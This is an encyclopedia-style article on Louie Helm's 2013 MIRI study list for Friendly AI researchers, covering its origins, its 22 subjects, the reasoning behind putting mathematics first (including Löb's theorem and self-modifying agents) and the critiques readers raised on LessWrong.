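# "Course recommendations for Friendliness researchers", the 2013 MIRI study list

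## The 2013 study list, its author and its purpose

*Course recommendations for Friendliness researchers* is a study guide that Louie Helm, deputy director of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), posted on the web forum LessWrong in January 2013. Helm wrote it for people who wanted to work on the theory of "Friendly AI" and did not know what to learn first. He picked 22 subjects, mostly in mathematics and computer science, and recommended courses and textbooks on them. The guide is an early curriculum for the field now known as AI alignment, which studies how to make AI systems reliably do what people want.

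A Friendly AI, in this usage, is an AI far more capable than people that reliably acts for their good. "Friendliness" refers to that property, not to a pleasant manner. In *Creating Friendly AI 1.0* (2001), MIRI's co-founder Eliezer Yudkowsky used "Friendly" to mean benevolent. He treated building a mind at or above the human level as a separate problem from whether it would benefit the world, since an AI could be brilliant and still be uncaring or hostile.

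Yudkowsky had founded the organisation with Brian and Sabine Atkins in July 2000, according to Timelines' *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute*. They called it the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, and its stated purpose was to create a Friendly AI that could improve itself. For a long time it did little research that outsiders could see. Luke Muehlhauser, its executive director when Helm's list came out, recalled in MIRI's *2013 in Review* that the institute had consisted only of Yudkowsky until 2004, and that from 2006 most of its effort had gone into outreach. The largest outreach project was the Singularity Summit, a yearly conference.

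In December 2012 the institute sold the Summit to Singularity University. It set most of the proceeds aside in a special fund for Friendly AI researchers, according to MIRI's *January 2013 Newsletter* (2013). Within weeks its leaders decided to concentrate on technical research, but they had few people to do it. The institute's research workshop of November 2012 had four participants, and at the end of 2013 Yudkowsky was still the only researcher among MIRI's five full-time employees. Helm's list dates from this period, when the institute had money to hire mathematicians but hardly any candidates.

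The institute openly regarded LessWrong as a recruiting ground. Yudkowsky had started the forum in February 2009, seeding it with his own essays from the blog *Overcoming Bias*, and its members discussed rationality, decision theory and the risks of advanced AI. According to Timelines, many people in the institute's visiting fellows programme had first come across the organisation on LessWrong.

### What the post offered

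Helm compiled the recommendations with a few of MIRI's interns. They chose specific courses from the catalogues of UC Berkeley, Stanford, MIT and Carnegie Mellon, so that a student at one of these universities could look up the course number and enrol. Set theory, for example, is MATH 135 at Berkeley. Helm asked students at the four universities to report whether the choices were good.

Most readers could not attend any of the four, so he added links to online courses, but warned that he and the interns had taken only a few of them. He was more confident in the textbooks. He wrote that the group had read nearly all of them, "along with many of their competitors", and he thought a strongly motivated person could learn the subjects alone by working through the exercises.

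The introduction to the post ended with a recruiting appeal. It asked anyone interested in Friendliness research who had already taken most of the subjects to write to Helm or to Malo Bourgon, MIRI's project manager. Helm explained that students in a top mathematics programme, surrounded by people just as clever, might not feel unusual, but MIRI wanted to talk to people who knew most of this material and rarely heard from them. The introduction asked everyone else to study the list and write when they were "ready to come work for us".

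Helm presumed, in a reply to a reader, that the courses and their prerequisites came to more than a bachelor's degree, but he did not hold people to the full list very strictly. One reader who knew some of the purer mathematics asked whether to get in touch already and whether there were summer internships. The reader was told that there were, and to send the dates and say what he or she wanted out of one. The list gave beginners a programme of study, and it also gave MIRI an easy way to find out who was serious, since anyone who wrote in after mastering model theory had already done a good deal of work.

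### Author, date and versions

Several sources confirm that Helm prepared the list. MIRI's *March Newsletter* (2013) credited him by name and title. When MIRI replaced the list in 2014 with a guide by the researcher Nate Soares, it again attributed the old list to Helm in its announcement, and Soares thanked Helm separately. Readers on LessWrong addressed their thanks to "Louie".

Helm wrote the text, including its jokes and first-person opening, while Muehlhauser had a smaller part and helped select the courses. Helm mentioned that Muehlhauser had joined him in searching the course handbooks for philosophy worth recommending. Muehlhauser also answered questions under the post, where he explained what "Louie and I" meant by calling Friendly AI mostly a mathematical problem. He wrote that they had left out formal epistemology, a field that turns philosophical questions into mathematics, for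 the time being because they had looked for a standard course or textbook and found none they would strongly recommend.

The post went up in the first half of January 2013. A comment elsewhere on LessWrong linked to it on 15 January. One reader of the post recommended an online game theory course that had just begun and guessed that latecomers could still join until the 13th or 14th.

Helm or a colleague later changed the wording. The surviving text uses the name MIRI, which MIRI (2013) announced only on 30 January, while the early commenters underneath still write "SI" for Singularity Institute. The text also gives Bourgon's email address at intelligence.org, where the institute did not open its website until February. The January newsletter was changed in the same way, since it uses the name MIRI throughout but went out during a fundraiser that closed on 20 January.

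An early commenter complained that the list contained nothing on game theory, but the surviving text ends with a recommendation to look into formal epistemology, game theory, decision theory and deep learning as well. Helm most likely added that line in response. If so, the mention of deep learning, the branch of AI that trains large neural networks, may also date from after January 2013, and it would be rash to cite it as foresight.

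A second version appeared on MIRI's own website. MIRI presented it in its 7 March newsletter as a new page of recommended courses for "MIRI Researchers", and by the end of the year was calling it "Recommended Courses for MIRI Math Researchers". MIRI did not explain why it had dropped "Friendliness" from the title. But when the organisation chose its own new name, it reported that researchers could feel awkward working for a body whose name sounded narrow or "partisan", and the same worry would apply to a page meant for mathematicians who had never heard of Friendly AI.

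### Why MIRI wanted young mathematicians

Muehlhauser joined the institute as an intern in April 2011 and was running it by November. Around June 2012 he set out the thinking behind the list in *Reaching young math/compsci talent*, one of a series of posts about ways to spend money on reducing the risk from AI. He argued that much of the work on Friendly AI requires new mathematics, so the institute should look for young talent in mathematics and computer science. Young people, he wrote, are more open to radical ideas such as AI risk, are not yet entrenched in careers and "status games", and are better at inventing new mathematics because cognitive ability declines with age.

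His readers challenged the last reason, about age. One asked whether the institute would turn away Edward Witten, the mathematical physicist, who was then 60. Muehlhauser replied that it obviously would not, and that aiming at the young did not mean excluding older people. Another commenter summarised a 1988 review by Simonton in *Psychological Bulletin*, which found that mathematicians' productivity peaks in their late twenties or early thirties and later falls to less than a quarter of the maximum. That seems to support Muehlhauser, but the review also found that the average quality of a contribution does not vary with age, and that exceptional researchers stay unusually prolific past their peak. The commenter then remembered once citing other studies that found middle-aged scientists to be the most productive, and a third reader pointed out that those studies used newer data. The claim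 about age was therefore shaky, and the argument for recruiting students rests more safely on the first two reasons, which concern willingness to change direction.

The drawbacks of this policy soon became clear. Looking back on the 2013 workshops, Muehlhauser noted that the participants were very bright but almost all under 30, with few publications. He now wanted more experienced people who knew the related results and productive research tactics and could write up their work for peer review.

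The 2012 post lists several recruiting projects, some with prices. A summer programme on rationality for mathematically gifted high school students would cost roughly $30,000. The institute could print the opening chapters of *Harry Potter and the Methods of Rationality*, Yudkowsky's fan fiction, cheaply in Taiwan and hand them out in leading mathematics and computer science departments. It could send promising students copies of *Global Catastrophic Risks*, an academic collection on threats to civilisation. With more money, it could have a presence at the International Mathematical Olympiad. Helm's list later included both books among the reading outside the regular courses.

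None of these projects would have helped a recruit who was already persuaded. A 20-year-old second-year university mathematics student commented under the post that they accepted the case for reducing AI risk, wanted to be a researcher, and needed to know what mathematics to study and from which textbooks. Someone else asked what specialised knowledge the institute lacked. A third reader suggested that Yudkowsky spend an hour listing the books an ideal collaborator would have read, so that volunteers could work through them together in an online group. The reader thought this could do as much good as the summer programme for very little effort. Muehlhauser told the 20-year-old to write to Louie Helm, so the institute was already sending such questions to Helm about seven months before he answered them publicly.

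### The reading list of 2010

LessWrong had been collecting study material for years, and on 17 June 2012 a commenter in the same discussion linked to some that suited such readers. A general guide from October 2010, *References & Resources for LessWrong*, told newcomers that they could follow most of the site with less than a secondary education. Friendly AI research required more background, and Vladimir Nesov had written a separate post for it, also in 2010, titled *Recommended Reading for Friendly AI Research*. Nesov was one of several researchers outside the institute who were developing new theories of decision-making on LessWrong and on a mailing list.

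Nesov's selection begins with Yudkowsky's essays, as an introduction to the problem. It then covers decision theory, the study of how an agent should choose, with Gary Drescher's book *Good and Real*, a draft by Yudkowsky and 13 LessWrong posts. It ends with a sequence of ten mathematics textbooks for a reader with a "rusty technical background", starting with an elementary introduction to category theory and continuing through topology, set theory, algebra and logic to graduate level. Nesov had recently been such a reader himself, and wrote that about a year earlier his attempts to think about decision theory had been inadequate and that studying mathematics had helped him significantly.

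It includes no programming, probability textbook or machine learning. A commenter objected that none of the references mentioned existing AI research, and asked whether this mathematics had ever contributed to a practical problem such as vision or language processing. The commenter warned that without some measure of progress on real systems, the forum risked becoming a mathematical social club. Nesov answered that the main mystery was how to define the goal of a Friendly AI. Efficient implementation depended on that answer, so there was no point in first learning to solve efficiently a problem that nobody wanted solved. The commenter agreed that the goal mattered but still favoured working on both at once, since people learn about a problem by trying to solve it. The commenter also thought that an AI that learned to predict human and social behaviour would already be a large step towards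 Friendliness. Nesov disagreed, because even unlimited data about how people react would not settle how to turn the data into a goal.

Like Nesov, Helm recommends set theory, logic and category theory, as well as Yudkowsky's essays and *Good and Real*. But he dropped topology and abstract algebra, gave decision theory no course of its own, and added a large block of computer science, along with probability, statistics, machine learning and a standard AI course. These changes address much of what the commenter criticized in 2010.

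The two lists also differed in what they offered readers. When a reader asked whether getting through all the mathematics was a sign of fitness for the research, Nesov would not say that it was. He could not claim that the "truckload of textbooks" would produce any results; he knew how to read textbooks but not how to make progress on Friendly AI. In November 2011 he added a note to the mathematics section saying he no longer endorsed its scope and emphasis, the gaps between its entries or some of the books. So the link posted in June 2012 for people asking what to study led to a syllabus that Nesov had already partly disowned. Unlike Nesov, Helm could offer an institute with a research fund and an email address to write to at the end.

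## Why the list put mathematics first, and what it contained

Helm at first thought Friendly AI was a programming problem. In *Course recommendations for Friendliness researchers*, he explained that he had changed his mind because nobody had yet formalised most of the theory behind self-reference, decision theory and general AI techniques, let alone solved the problems in it. Formalising a problem means stating it so exactly that a mathematician can check whether a proposed answer is right. He therefore told people who asked what to study to "Go study math and theoretical computer science."

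The list put mathematics first because a programmer can only write a program for a task that somebody can state. Everyone knows what a correctly sorted list of names looks like, so sorting is an engineering problem. In 2013, nobody could state as exactly what it means for an agent to choose the best available action, or when it may trust its own reasoning, and better programmers and faster computers would not have supplied those definitions.

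In *A Guide to MIRI's Research*, Soares gave an example from decision theory. A short program represents a universe in which action One leads to a low outcome, Two to a medium one and Three to a high one. An agent in this universe looks up the high outcome in a faulty table that pairs it with Two, so it picks Two and gets the medium outcome. Anyone who reads the code will think the agent should have picked Three. But the agent is part of a fixed program and always outputs Two, so it is unclear what "if it had picked Three" means. To evaluate that possibility, someone has to construct a different universe in which the agent picks Three.

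In a program this small, one could change the agent's output by hand. This stops working once the universe also contains a copy of the agent, or another program that predicts it, because it is unclear what else should change along with the output. Soares wrote that satisfactory theories of such reasoning did not yet exist. He thought the difficulty would remain even with unlimited computing power and full knowledge of the universe and human preferences.

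Soares also conceded that engineers often build things that work before the theory exists, but he considered this imprudent for systems that might become superintelligent. The case for mathematics first therefore depends on the claim that the first serious failure might be beyond repair. Otherwise, people could reasonably start with programming, building weak systems and learning the theory from their failures.

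### Turning philosophy into mathematics

Muehlhauser had recently told someone that most of the problems in Yudkowsky's planned series, *Open Problems in Friendly AI*, were still philosophy. Because that seemed to contradict Helm, Muehlhauser explained under the post that researchers would first have to turn the philosophical questions into mathematical ones and then solve those, and that the first step would itself probably require new mathematics. Clever programming might matter later, but for the time being MIRI wanted to hire great mathematicians, not great programmers.

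He gave two examples of philosophy that had become mathematics. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern did this for rational choice. They set out a few consistency conditions on an agent's preferences between gambles, such as that if it prefers A to B and B to C, it also prefers A to C. They then proved that any agent meeting these conditions behaves as if it gave each outcome a number, its utility, and always chose the gamble with the highest probability-weighted average utility. Claude Shannon did something similar for information. In his theory, a source that produces messages with probabilities p₁, p₂ and so on yields an average of −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ bits per message. A fair coin toss yields one bit, and a toss whose result is certain yields none.

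The essay *So You Want to Save the World* cites the same two cases as a reason for optimism about Friendly AI, along with Andrey Kolmogorov's work on complexity and Ray Solomonoff's work on induction (drawing general conclusions from experience). MIRI's *From Philosophy to Math to Engineering* adds the example of causation. Philosophers argued for centuries over how anyone could learn what causes what. In the 1990s, Judea Pearl and others showed mathematically that observations without experiments are sometimes enough. Engineers then wrote software that finds causal relations in a data set within seconds.

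These successes were picked out afterwards, so they don't show how often such attempts fail. MIRI warned that people are much worse at turning philosophy into mathematics without leaving anything out than at turning mathematics into engineering. It gave the example of Solomonoff's theory, which predicts the next observation by considering every computer program that could have produced the observations so far and giving shorter programs more weight. MIRI argued that the theory does not fully solve the problem of induction, although some very sophisticated thinkers had concluded that it did. According to Soares, one gap is that the theory assumes a predictor outside the world it predicts, whereas a real AI runs on a computer inside that world.

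Muehlhauser originally wrote that Friendly AI would probably need new "fundamental" mathematics. A commenter asked him to stop saying so without justification, arguing that existing mathematics seemed powerful enough to express most problems and that it was premature to expect something on the scale of category theory while everyone was still so confused. Muehlhauser agreed that he was not at all confident of that and deleted "fundamental". He kept "new", which the commenter had also found suspicious, though the commenter accepted that clarifying Friendly AI would almost certainly take nontrivial mathematical work. Someone in the same exchange defended bringing in mathematicians, arguing that only a mathematical theory would give an accurate enough understanding, and suggested training in logic, type theory, formal languages, probability and computability, most of which appear in Helm's list.

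### The 22 subjects

Helm arranged the subjects in sequence, and in the later entries he refers to what the student has already learned. The table gives his order, with Berkeley course numbers. The grouping in the last column is not his.

| No. | Subject | Berkeley course | Group |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Cognitive science | COGSCI C127 | Minds |
| 2 | Heuristics and biases | ECON 119 | Minds |
| 3 | Functional programming | COMPSCI 61A | Programming and computation |
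| 4 | Discrete mathematics | MATH 55 | Programming and computation |
| 5 | Linear algebra | MATH 110 | Probability and learning |
| 6 | Set theory | MATH 135 | Logic |
| 7 | Mathematical logic | MATH 125A | Logic |
| 8 | Efficient algorithms and intractable problems | COMPSCI 170 | Programming and computation |
| 9 | Numerical analysis | MATH 128A | Programming and computation |
| 10 | Computability and complexity | COMPSCI 172 | Programming and computation |
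| 11 | Quantum computing | COMPSCI 191 | Programming and computation |
| 12 | Parallel computing | COMPSCI 273 | Programming and computation |
| 13 | Automated program verification | EE 219C | Programming and computation |
| 14 | Combinatorics and discrete probability | COMPSCI 174 | Probability and learning |
| 15 | Bayesian modelling and inference | STAT 210A | Probability and learning |
| 16 | Probability theory | MATH 218A/B | Probability and learning |
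| 17 | Machine learning | COMPSCI 189 | Probability and learning |
| 18 | Artificial intelligence | COMPSCI 188 | Probability and learning |
| 19 | Incompleteness and undecidability | MATH 136 | Logic |
| 20 | Metamathematics | MATH 225A/B | Logic |
| 21 | Model theory | MATH 229 | Logic |
| 22 | Category theory | MATH 245A | Logic |

Helm began with the human mind because it is the only general-purpose intelligence that anyone can examine. The list includes cognitive science, which covers how the mind works, and a course on heuristics and biases. Helm wrote that the brain takes shortcuts and that the resulting errors do not feel like errors to the person making them, so a researcher has to learn to correct for them.

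Helm recommended functional programming because it makes it easier to prove things about programs. In the more common imperative style, a program works by changing stored data as it runs. Suppose a function adds its input to a running total and returns the total. If it receives the number 3 twice, it returns two different answers, and anyone who wants to prove something about it has to keep track of everything else that might have changed the total. A purely functional program has no such total to change, so the same input always gives the same output, and a proof can treat the function like one in ordinary algebra. Helm hoped that programmers would write the first self-modifying AIs in functional languages, and suggested learning Haskell or Scheme.

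He put this too strongly when he wrote that imperative languages cannot be "efficiently machine checked for safety or correctness". After a reader objected to the contrast, he acknowledged that there is a continuum between the two styles and that a badly written functional program can be harder to check than a well-written imperative one. He also recommended functional programming because students normally take no courses in it, while they would take plenty of imperative ones whatever he recommended.

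Ten places later in the list, Helm used the skill in the course on program verification. Formal verification means proving, with a machine checking each step, that a program meets its specification. Helm argued that large programs without such proofs are reliably full of errors, and that errors in an AI could cause disasters. But a verified program can still behave badly if its specification is wrong, and nobody could write a specification for Friendliness, so the theoretical work had to come first.

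Helm recommended discrete mathematics, which deals with separate objects such as whole numbers and networks, because computers work in separate steps and most engineers study calculus instead. The algorithms course teaches students to work out a program's running time before running it. Numerical analysis teaches them to keep small errors in the data from growing into large errors in the answer, and computability theory covers what any computer can do at all. Helm included quantum computing because the universe runs on quantum physics, so researchers need to look beyond ordinary computers to understand the theoretical limits of efficient computation. Parallel computing was the most practical choice. He expected early AIs to need many processors at once, but he considered most of the field's problems solved, so students would only need to apply its existing methods.

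An AI has to act under uncertainty, and Helm thought probability plays the same role in AI that logic plays in mathematics. He wanted students to learn to calculate with probabilities first and study the pure theory later, because they would one day have to extend that theory. Linear algebra, the mathematics of vectors and matrices, came early because machine learning depends on it.

In statistics, he favoured Bayesian methods over frequentist ones, which he called dominant. Frequentist methods judge a procedure by how often it would err over many repetitions. Bayesian methods treat a probability as a degree of belief and revise it by Bayes' theorem, P(H|E) = P(E|H)P(H)/P(E), where H is a hypothesis and E the evidence. Suppose that 1 per cent of programs contain a certain fault, and that a test detects 90 per cent of faulty programs but also flags 5 per cent of sound ones. If the test flags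 a program, the probability that it has the fault is 0.009/(0.009 + 0.0495), or about 15 per cent.

Helm called the Bayesian approach "knowably correct" and frequentist statistics a set of special-purpose methods that often fail without warning. His preference is reasonable for the theory of AI, because an agent that must decide about a single case needs degrees of belief, but he was too confident in extending it to statistics in general. Frequentists also accept Bayes' theorem. They object that the answer depends on the starting probability, which the example provided but researchers often have to choose without good evidence.

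Helm valued machine learning techniques such as clustering, which sorts data into groups, because they give exact definitions to ideas that are confused in ordinary English. Muehlhauser described the same move from philosophy to mathematics. The artificial intelligence course came next, and Helm told students they would find many useful techniques there but no general AI algorithms. "We're gonna have to go back to mathematics", he wrote, and the last four subjects are all mathematical.

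Helm chose *Structure and Interpretation of Computer Programs*, a classic MIT text that uses Scheme, for functional programming. He chose Kenneth Rosen's *Discrete Mathematics and Its Applications* and, for computability, Michael Sipser's introduction to the theory of computation. He also recommended *Probability and Computing* for discrete probability and Christopher Bishop's *Pattern Recognition and Machine Learning*. The set theory text on MIRI's course list was Paul Halmos's *Naive Set Theory*, which is about 100 pages long and dense but not difficult, according to a reader's *Book Review*.

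### Logic and the AI that rewrites itself

Set theory and mathematical logic came early in the sequence because they teach students how to formalise ideas. Helm wrote that set theory introduces students to capturing an intuition in axioms, finding what is wrong with the axioms and repairing them. For example, mathematicians once assumed that every property defines a set of all the things that have it. This leads to a contradiction, because the set of all sets that are not members of themselves would be a member of itself if and only if it were not. Mathematicians repaired the axiom by letting a property pick out members only from a set that already exists. The repaired version is called the axiom of specification and is the subject of Halmos's second chapter.

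The courses at the end of the list concern what formal systems can prove about themselves. Helm summarised Kurt Gödel's two incompleteness theorems loosely there, writing that no finite set of axioms can decide all arithmetical statements as true or false. Gödel's first theorem applies to any consistent system that includes a modest amount of arithmetic and whose axioms a computer could list, even if there are infinitely many. Such a system can neither prove nor refute some arithmetical statement, though the statement is still true or false of the ordinary whole numbers.

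Helm also wrote that no "self-referential" axioms can "believe" in their own consistency. Gödel's second theorem shows that a consistent system with enough arithmetic cannot prove its own consistency. Self-reference alone does not rule out such a proof. The logician Dan Willard constructed weaker, consistent systems that contain an axiom asserting their own consistency.

Löb's theorem extends Gödel's second theorem, and it creates the difficulty for an AI that modifies itself. For the formal system T, the theorem states that if T proves "if T proves X, then X", then T proves X. The proof uses a sentence S that is equivalent to "if T proves S, then X".

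1. If T proves S, then T also proves that it proves S. Together with what S states, this gives a proof of X. T can carry out this reasoning itself, so T proves "if T proves S, then T proves X".
2. By assumption, T proves "if T proves X, then X". Joining the two, T proves "if T proves S, then X".
3. But that is just what S states, so T proves S. It follows that T proves "T proves S", and hence X.

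A consistent system can prove "if X is provable in this system, then X is true" only if it also proves X. Gödel's second incompleteness theorem is the case where X is a falsehood such as 0 = 1.

Take an AI that acts only when it has proved in T that the action is safe, and that is considering whether to build a more capable successor that follows the same rule. A successor whose every action the AI could work out in advance would be of little use, so the AI needs a general guarantee that any action the successor proves safe in T is safe. By Löb's theorem, T can prove this for a given action only if T already proves that the action is safe. Suppose T proves that releasing a certain poison is unsafe. If T also proved the general guarantee, it would prove that releasing the poison is safe, and T would contradict itself. So the AI cannot approve a successor that reasons exactly as it does, even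 if T is perfectly reliable.

One way around this problem is to use a hierarchy of proof systems, but it limits how many times an AI can rewrite itself. Level 0 is ordinary arithmetic, and each higher level adds the principle that whatever the level below it proves is true. An AI that reasons at level 100 can prove that the conclusions of a level 99 successor are true, and so can approve it. That successor can approve one at level 98. After 100 rewrites the AI is at level 0 and can't approve another successor in the chain. Each successor can also prove less than the one before, even if it is faster or better informed. Starting at level 1,000 only delays the end of the chain, and an AI that improves itself in many small steps could use up any fixed number of levels.

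MIRI's researchers called an agent that avoids this loss a tiling agent: it can approve a series of successors like itself without losing its goals or its standards of proof. According to MIRI, a 2013 paper by Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff expressed a toy version of one part of the problem of stable self-modification in mathematics, in order to gain insight into it. MIRI did not claim that the paper had solved that part. The difficulty arises because the AI requires proof and does not settle for strong evidence. Helm's demand for formal verification makes that standard natural, because if programmers should prove an AI's code correct before running it, an AI that writes its own code should presumably do the same.

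Löb's theorem can also help programs cooperate. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, each of two players does better by defecting whatever the other does, yet both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. Douglas Hofstadter argued that two equally rational players would reason alike and therefore cooperate, an idea he called superrationality. MIRI credited Patrick LaVictoire and other participants in its workshops with turning most of this idea into mathematics. Suppose two programs can read each other's code, and each cooperates exactly when it can prove that the other will. Let X be "both cooperate". If X is provable, each program will find the proof and cooperate, so X is true. The programs' proof system can prove this conditional, so by Löb's theorem it also proves X, and both programs cooperate (assuming that they search long enough to find the proof).

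Helm expected metamathematics, which studies proof systems from outside, to offer clues to the self-trust problem, but wrote that it was "definitely not the whole answer". He described model theory as a formal way to understand what "true" means. It studies the structures that satisfy a set of axioms, and a statement that the axioms leave undecided is true in some of these structures and false in others. His case for category theory was the most speculative. Category theory lets mathematicians check whether structures in one field match those in another, and he thought it might bring in useful tools for dealing with self-reference, truth and consistency.

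### Reading outside the courses

Helm added six recommendations from outside the university catalogues and told students when to read each one. They could start immediately with *Harry Potter and the Methods of Rationality*, which he thought reliably persuaded readers that Friendly AI mattered and that they should do something about it, and then skim *Global Catastrophic Risks*. He wanted them to read the Sequences, Yudkowsky's essays on rationality, before they got far into an academic career. He wrote that he knew people who had spent five years at college repeating what their teachers wanted to hear and had learned nothing. He recommended *Good and Real* for its treatment of choice and free will, to be read after the quantum computing course.

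The fifth recommendation was MIRI's own research, by then more than 30 papers. Their topics included how an AI might combine the values of many people, which ethical theories would suit a Friendly AI, and when AI would arrive. Helm warned that most of a recruit's work would be more technical than these papers.

Students were to read Marcus Hutter's *Universal Artificial Intelligence* only after finishing most of the courses. Hutter's book describes AIXI, an ideal agent that combines Solomonoff's method of prediction with the pursuit of reward. No real computer could run AIXI, but Helm thought it a reasonable model for studying how the most powerful kinds of AI would behave. AIXI has the same gap as Solomonoff's theory, since it too is not part of its environment. Soares noted another shortcoming, which is that AIXI pursues rewards that depend on what it observes, whereas MIRI wanted an agent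 with goals about the outside world.

The post's last line listed four extra fields for which Helm gave no courses, books or reasons: formal epistemology, game theory, decision theory and deep learning. The omission is surprising for decision theory, because he had named it at the start of the post among the areas that made Friendly AI a mathematical problem, and had told students of discrete mathematics to learn enough graph theory to prepare for it.

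## The case for other subjects or a shorter list

The reader who noticed that *Course recommendations for Friendliness researchers* originally contained no game theory wanted more than the one-line mention it now has. The reader argued that an AI that deals with other agents needs game theory, and that an AI that tries to combine many people's preferences needs social choice theory, the study of how voting and similar procedures turn individual preferences into a group decision. The reader also asked for mechanism design, the study of how to write rules so that self-interested participants produce a good result. Another commenter recommended *Public Choice III*, which has more than 100 pages on how different voting systems combine preferences.

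A small example shows why an AI could not just go by majority opinion. Ann ranks three options A, B, C. Ben ranks them B, C, A, and Cat ranks them C, A, B. Two people prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A. If they vote on A against B and then put the winner against C, C wins, but if they start with B against C, A wins, so whoever sets the order of the votes can pick the result. The majority's preferences also form a cycle, which breaks the consistency condition that von Neumann and Morgenstern placed on a rational agent, so an AI can't treat the group as one person with one utility function. MIRI had already published papers on combining people's values, so it is odd that Helm gave students no course or textbook on the subject.

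Another suggestion was cryptography, from a computer science graduate who had never taken at least seven of the recommended courses and thought a cursory knowledge of most of them would do for the time being. Cryptographers have a notion of "provable security", which this reader considered the nearest existing thing to provable Friendliness. They prove that anyone who could break a certain cipher efficiently could also efficiently solve a mathematical problem that experts believe to be hard, such as factoring very large numbers. The proof depends on that belief being right and on how "break" is defined. If the definition leaves out timing, for example, the proof may not apply to an attacker who finds the key by measuring how long a device takes to compute. The reader wanted students to see how far mathematicians had got after thousands of working years on such questions. Their experience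 would have been a useful warning next to Helm's praise of formal verification, but he kept cryptography off the list.

### Human values and the philosophy courses

One commenter objected that Friendliness researchers also need to study what people value and how the brain implements those values. The commenter suspected the field of relying on an unstated plan to find a general theory of how to idealise ethical views and a general method of working out a mind's structure from brain data, then apply both to human beings. The commenter called this somewhat utopian and expected faster progress from close work with the rough and fallible models that psychologists and neuroscientists were already producing. The commenter also considered upbringing and culture important, because a brain that grew up without language or company would be a poor source of values for an AI.

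Helm agreed that the subject was missing but blamed the universities. He said that few of them taught even heuristics and biases, and that he would have recommended plenty of philosophy and psychology if most of the courses had not been "so horribly wrong". He and Muehlhauser had found only a minority of philosophy courses worth taking at Carnegie Mellon, a few at MIT and perhaps two or three at Oxford. He added that there were no respectable mainstream textbooks to recommend yet, and that he and Muehlhauser were unhappy about having to send people to a blog. A reader reassured him that younger mathematicians already learned a lot from blogs, such as Terence Tao's.

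This doesn't explain the gap very well. Carnegie Mellon and MIT were two of the four universities whose courses Helm listed, so he could have put the acceptable ones in the table. Muehlhauser had also found some suitable books. Shortly before the list came out, he had proposed on LessWrong that philosophy students begin with modern formal methods and the science of human reasoning, and leave Plato and Kant for later. His core readings included a handbook with chapters on moral judgement and decision-making, a collection on the neuroscience of preference and choice, and a book on Bayesian scientific reasoning. The others covered rationality, logic, AI, computation (Sipser again) and modern physics. He wanted ethics to use more moral psychology, decision theory and game theory, and to rely less on intuition. He said he was writing for amateurs and for students who might work on Friendly AI,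 and that Helm was putting together a list of university classes.

A philosophy teacher replied that Muehlhauser was wrong about the discipline. In his training he had read more Kahneman and Tversky, the psychologists who founded research on heuristics and biases, than Plato or Kant, and he gave Aristotle's logic less than one lecture in his own course. He also defended older philosophers who had worked closely with the science of their time, such as Rudolf Carnap and Hans Reichenbach. Muehlhauser answered that this training was unusual, because the head of the teacher's dissertation committee had co-written work that Pearl built on. The teacher accepted that his education might have been odd, but guessed that 20 to 25 per cent of the teaching in leading departments was similar. He admitted that he had no data, and pointed out that Muehlhauser didn't either. Helm's count of two or three good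 courses at Oxford has the same weakness, since he judged by course handbooks.

The thread under the list contains a better defence of leaving human values out. When a reader asked about adding biology, medicine or ecology, Helm replied that these were too specific for a first design. He expected that design to be small enough for people to prove things about it, and wanted its programmers to build in as few arbitrary decisions as possible. He said they could hire a medical expert near the end if they needed one. Another commenter added that much of the hard theory would be just as important to someone who wanted an AI to maximise paper clips and to be sure that it kept doing so. Löb's theorem does create the same difficulty whatever the AI's goal.

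But Friendliness also depends on which goal the AI has. A philosophy student later commented on the post that there seemed to be two problems, finding values that would make an AI friendly and getting the AI to hold exactly those values. The student guessed that most of the mathematics belonged to the second problem and asked how to work on the first. Helm's list had little on that first problem apart from *Good and Real* and the Sequences. A reader of a more recent guide for beginners made a similar complaint, finding it heavily focused on AI and light on human values, which behavioural scientists have studied for decades.

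### Programming, numbers and a misremembered textbook

The longest argument in the thread was about functional programming. The critic, whom others there call jimrandomh, warned Helm against exposing programmers to ideology. He thought the choice between functional and imperative programming mattered less for proving things than a language's complexity and the quality of its type system, the rules it uses to reject programs that mix up different kinds of data. He saw the two as styles that most major languages support, and mentioned a tool that can translate much C# code from one to the other without changing what it does. He thought nobody became a very good programmer without knowing both.

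Someone else argued that a machine can translate any program into any other general-purpose language, so functional programs could be at most somewhat easier to check. The reply was that mechanically translated code is much harder to prove correct. A programmer who has the proof in mind can tell the proving software, for example, that a function always returns a positive number. The software proves this once and relies on it afterwards, which saves a great deal of searching. On this account, the programmer's planning matters at least as much as the language. In 2009, Gerwin Klein and colleagues had already finished a machine-checked proof that seL4, the core of an operating system, meets its specification. They wrote seL4 in C, an imperative language, though they first built a prototype in Haskell, a functional language.

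Haskell, one of the two languages Helm suggested, also drew a complaint about debugging. Haskell normally computes a value only when something needs it, so messages that a programmer inserts to trace a fault can appear in a confusing order. Defenders answered that functional languages don't have to work this way, and that functions without hidden dependencies are easier to test. This dispute doesn't affect Helm's narrower reason for recommending a functional programming course, which was that students would otherwise take none.

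Helm wrote that most programmers skip numerical analysis, but that for Friendliness researchers "getting the right answer is very much required". A reader corrected him, saying that the field is mostly about recognising when an answer will be wrong and working out how large the error could be. Suppose a computer that keeps six digits subtracts 1.234561 from 1.234567. It rounds them to 1.23456 and 1.23457 and gets 0.00001, while the true difference is 0.000006. Rounding changed each number by less than 0.0003 per cent, but the answer is 67 per cent too large.

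Another reader liked the list but thought numerical analysis and parallel computing did not belong on it, because researchers were far from writing the program. This reader would have spent the time on a broad survey of mathematics and on Pearl's books, which show how to turn an intuitive idea into a formal one. The objection follows from Helm's own premise that the theory had to come first.

A reader asked why Helm recommended Rosen's discrete mathematics textbook when its Amazon reviews were uniformly negative. Helm recalled that Berkeley taught from it and that someone he respected had thought it good, probably because they saw its difficulty as an advantage for very bright students. One reader suspected that clever people also learn more if they read an easier book first. Someone who knew the book said Helm must have misremembered, because it is clear, elementary and so wordy that examples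 take up about half of it. The bad reviews probably came from students meeting proofs for the first time. The book was therefore a reasonable choice, but Helm had defended it for a difficulty it didn't have. His claim that the group had read nearly all the textbooks may well be true, but he evidently relied on other people's judgement for some of them.

### A double major, and a charge of uselessness

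One reader estimated that the whole programme roughly equalled a double major in computer science and mathematics at a major university, without the required general courses. Another, who had no easy access to a major university, noted that studying it all online would earn far less recognition. The online functional programming course had already finished, with no repeat planned. A graduate who wanted affordable classroom teaching heard that Finnish universities were mostly free, even for foreigners, but generally expected master's students to have a first degree in a similar subject.

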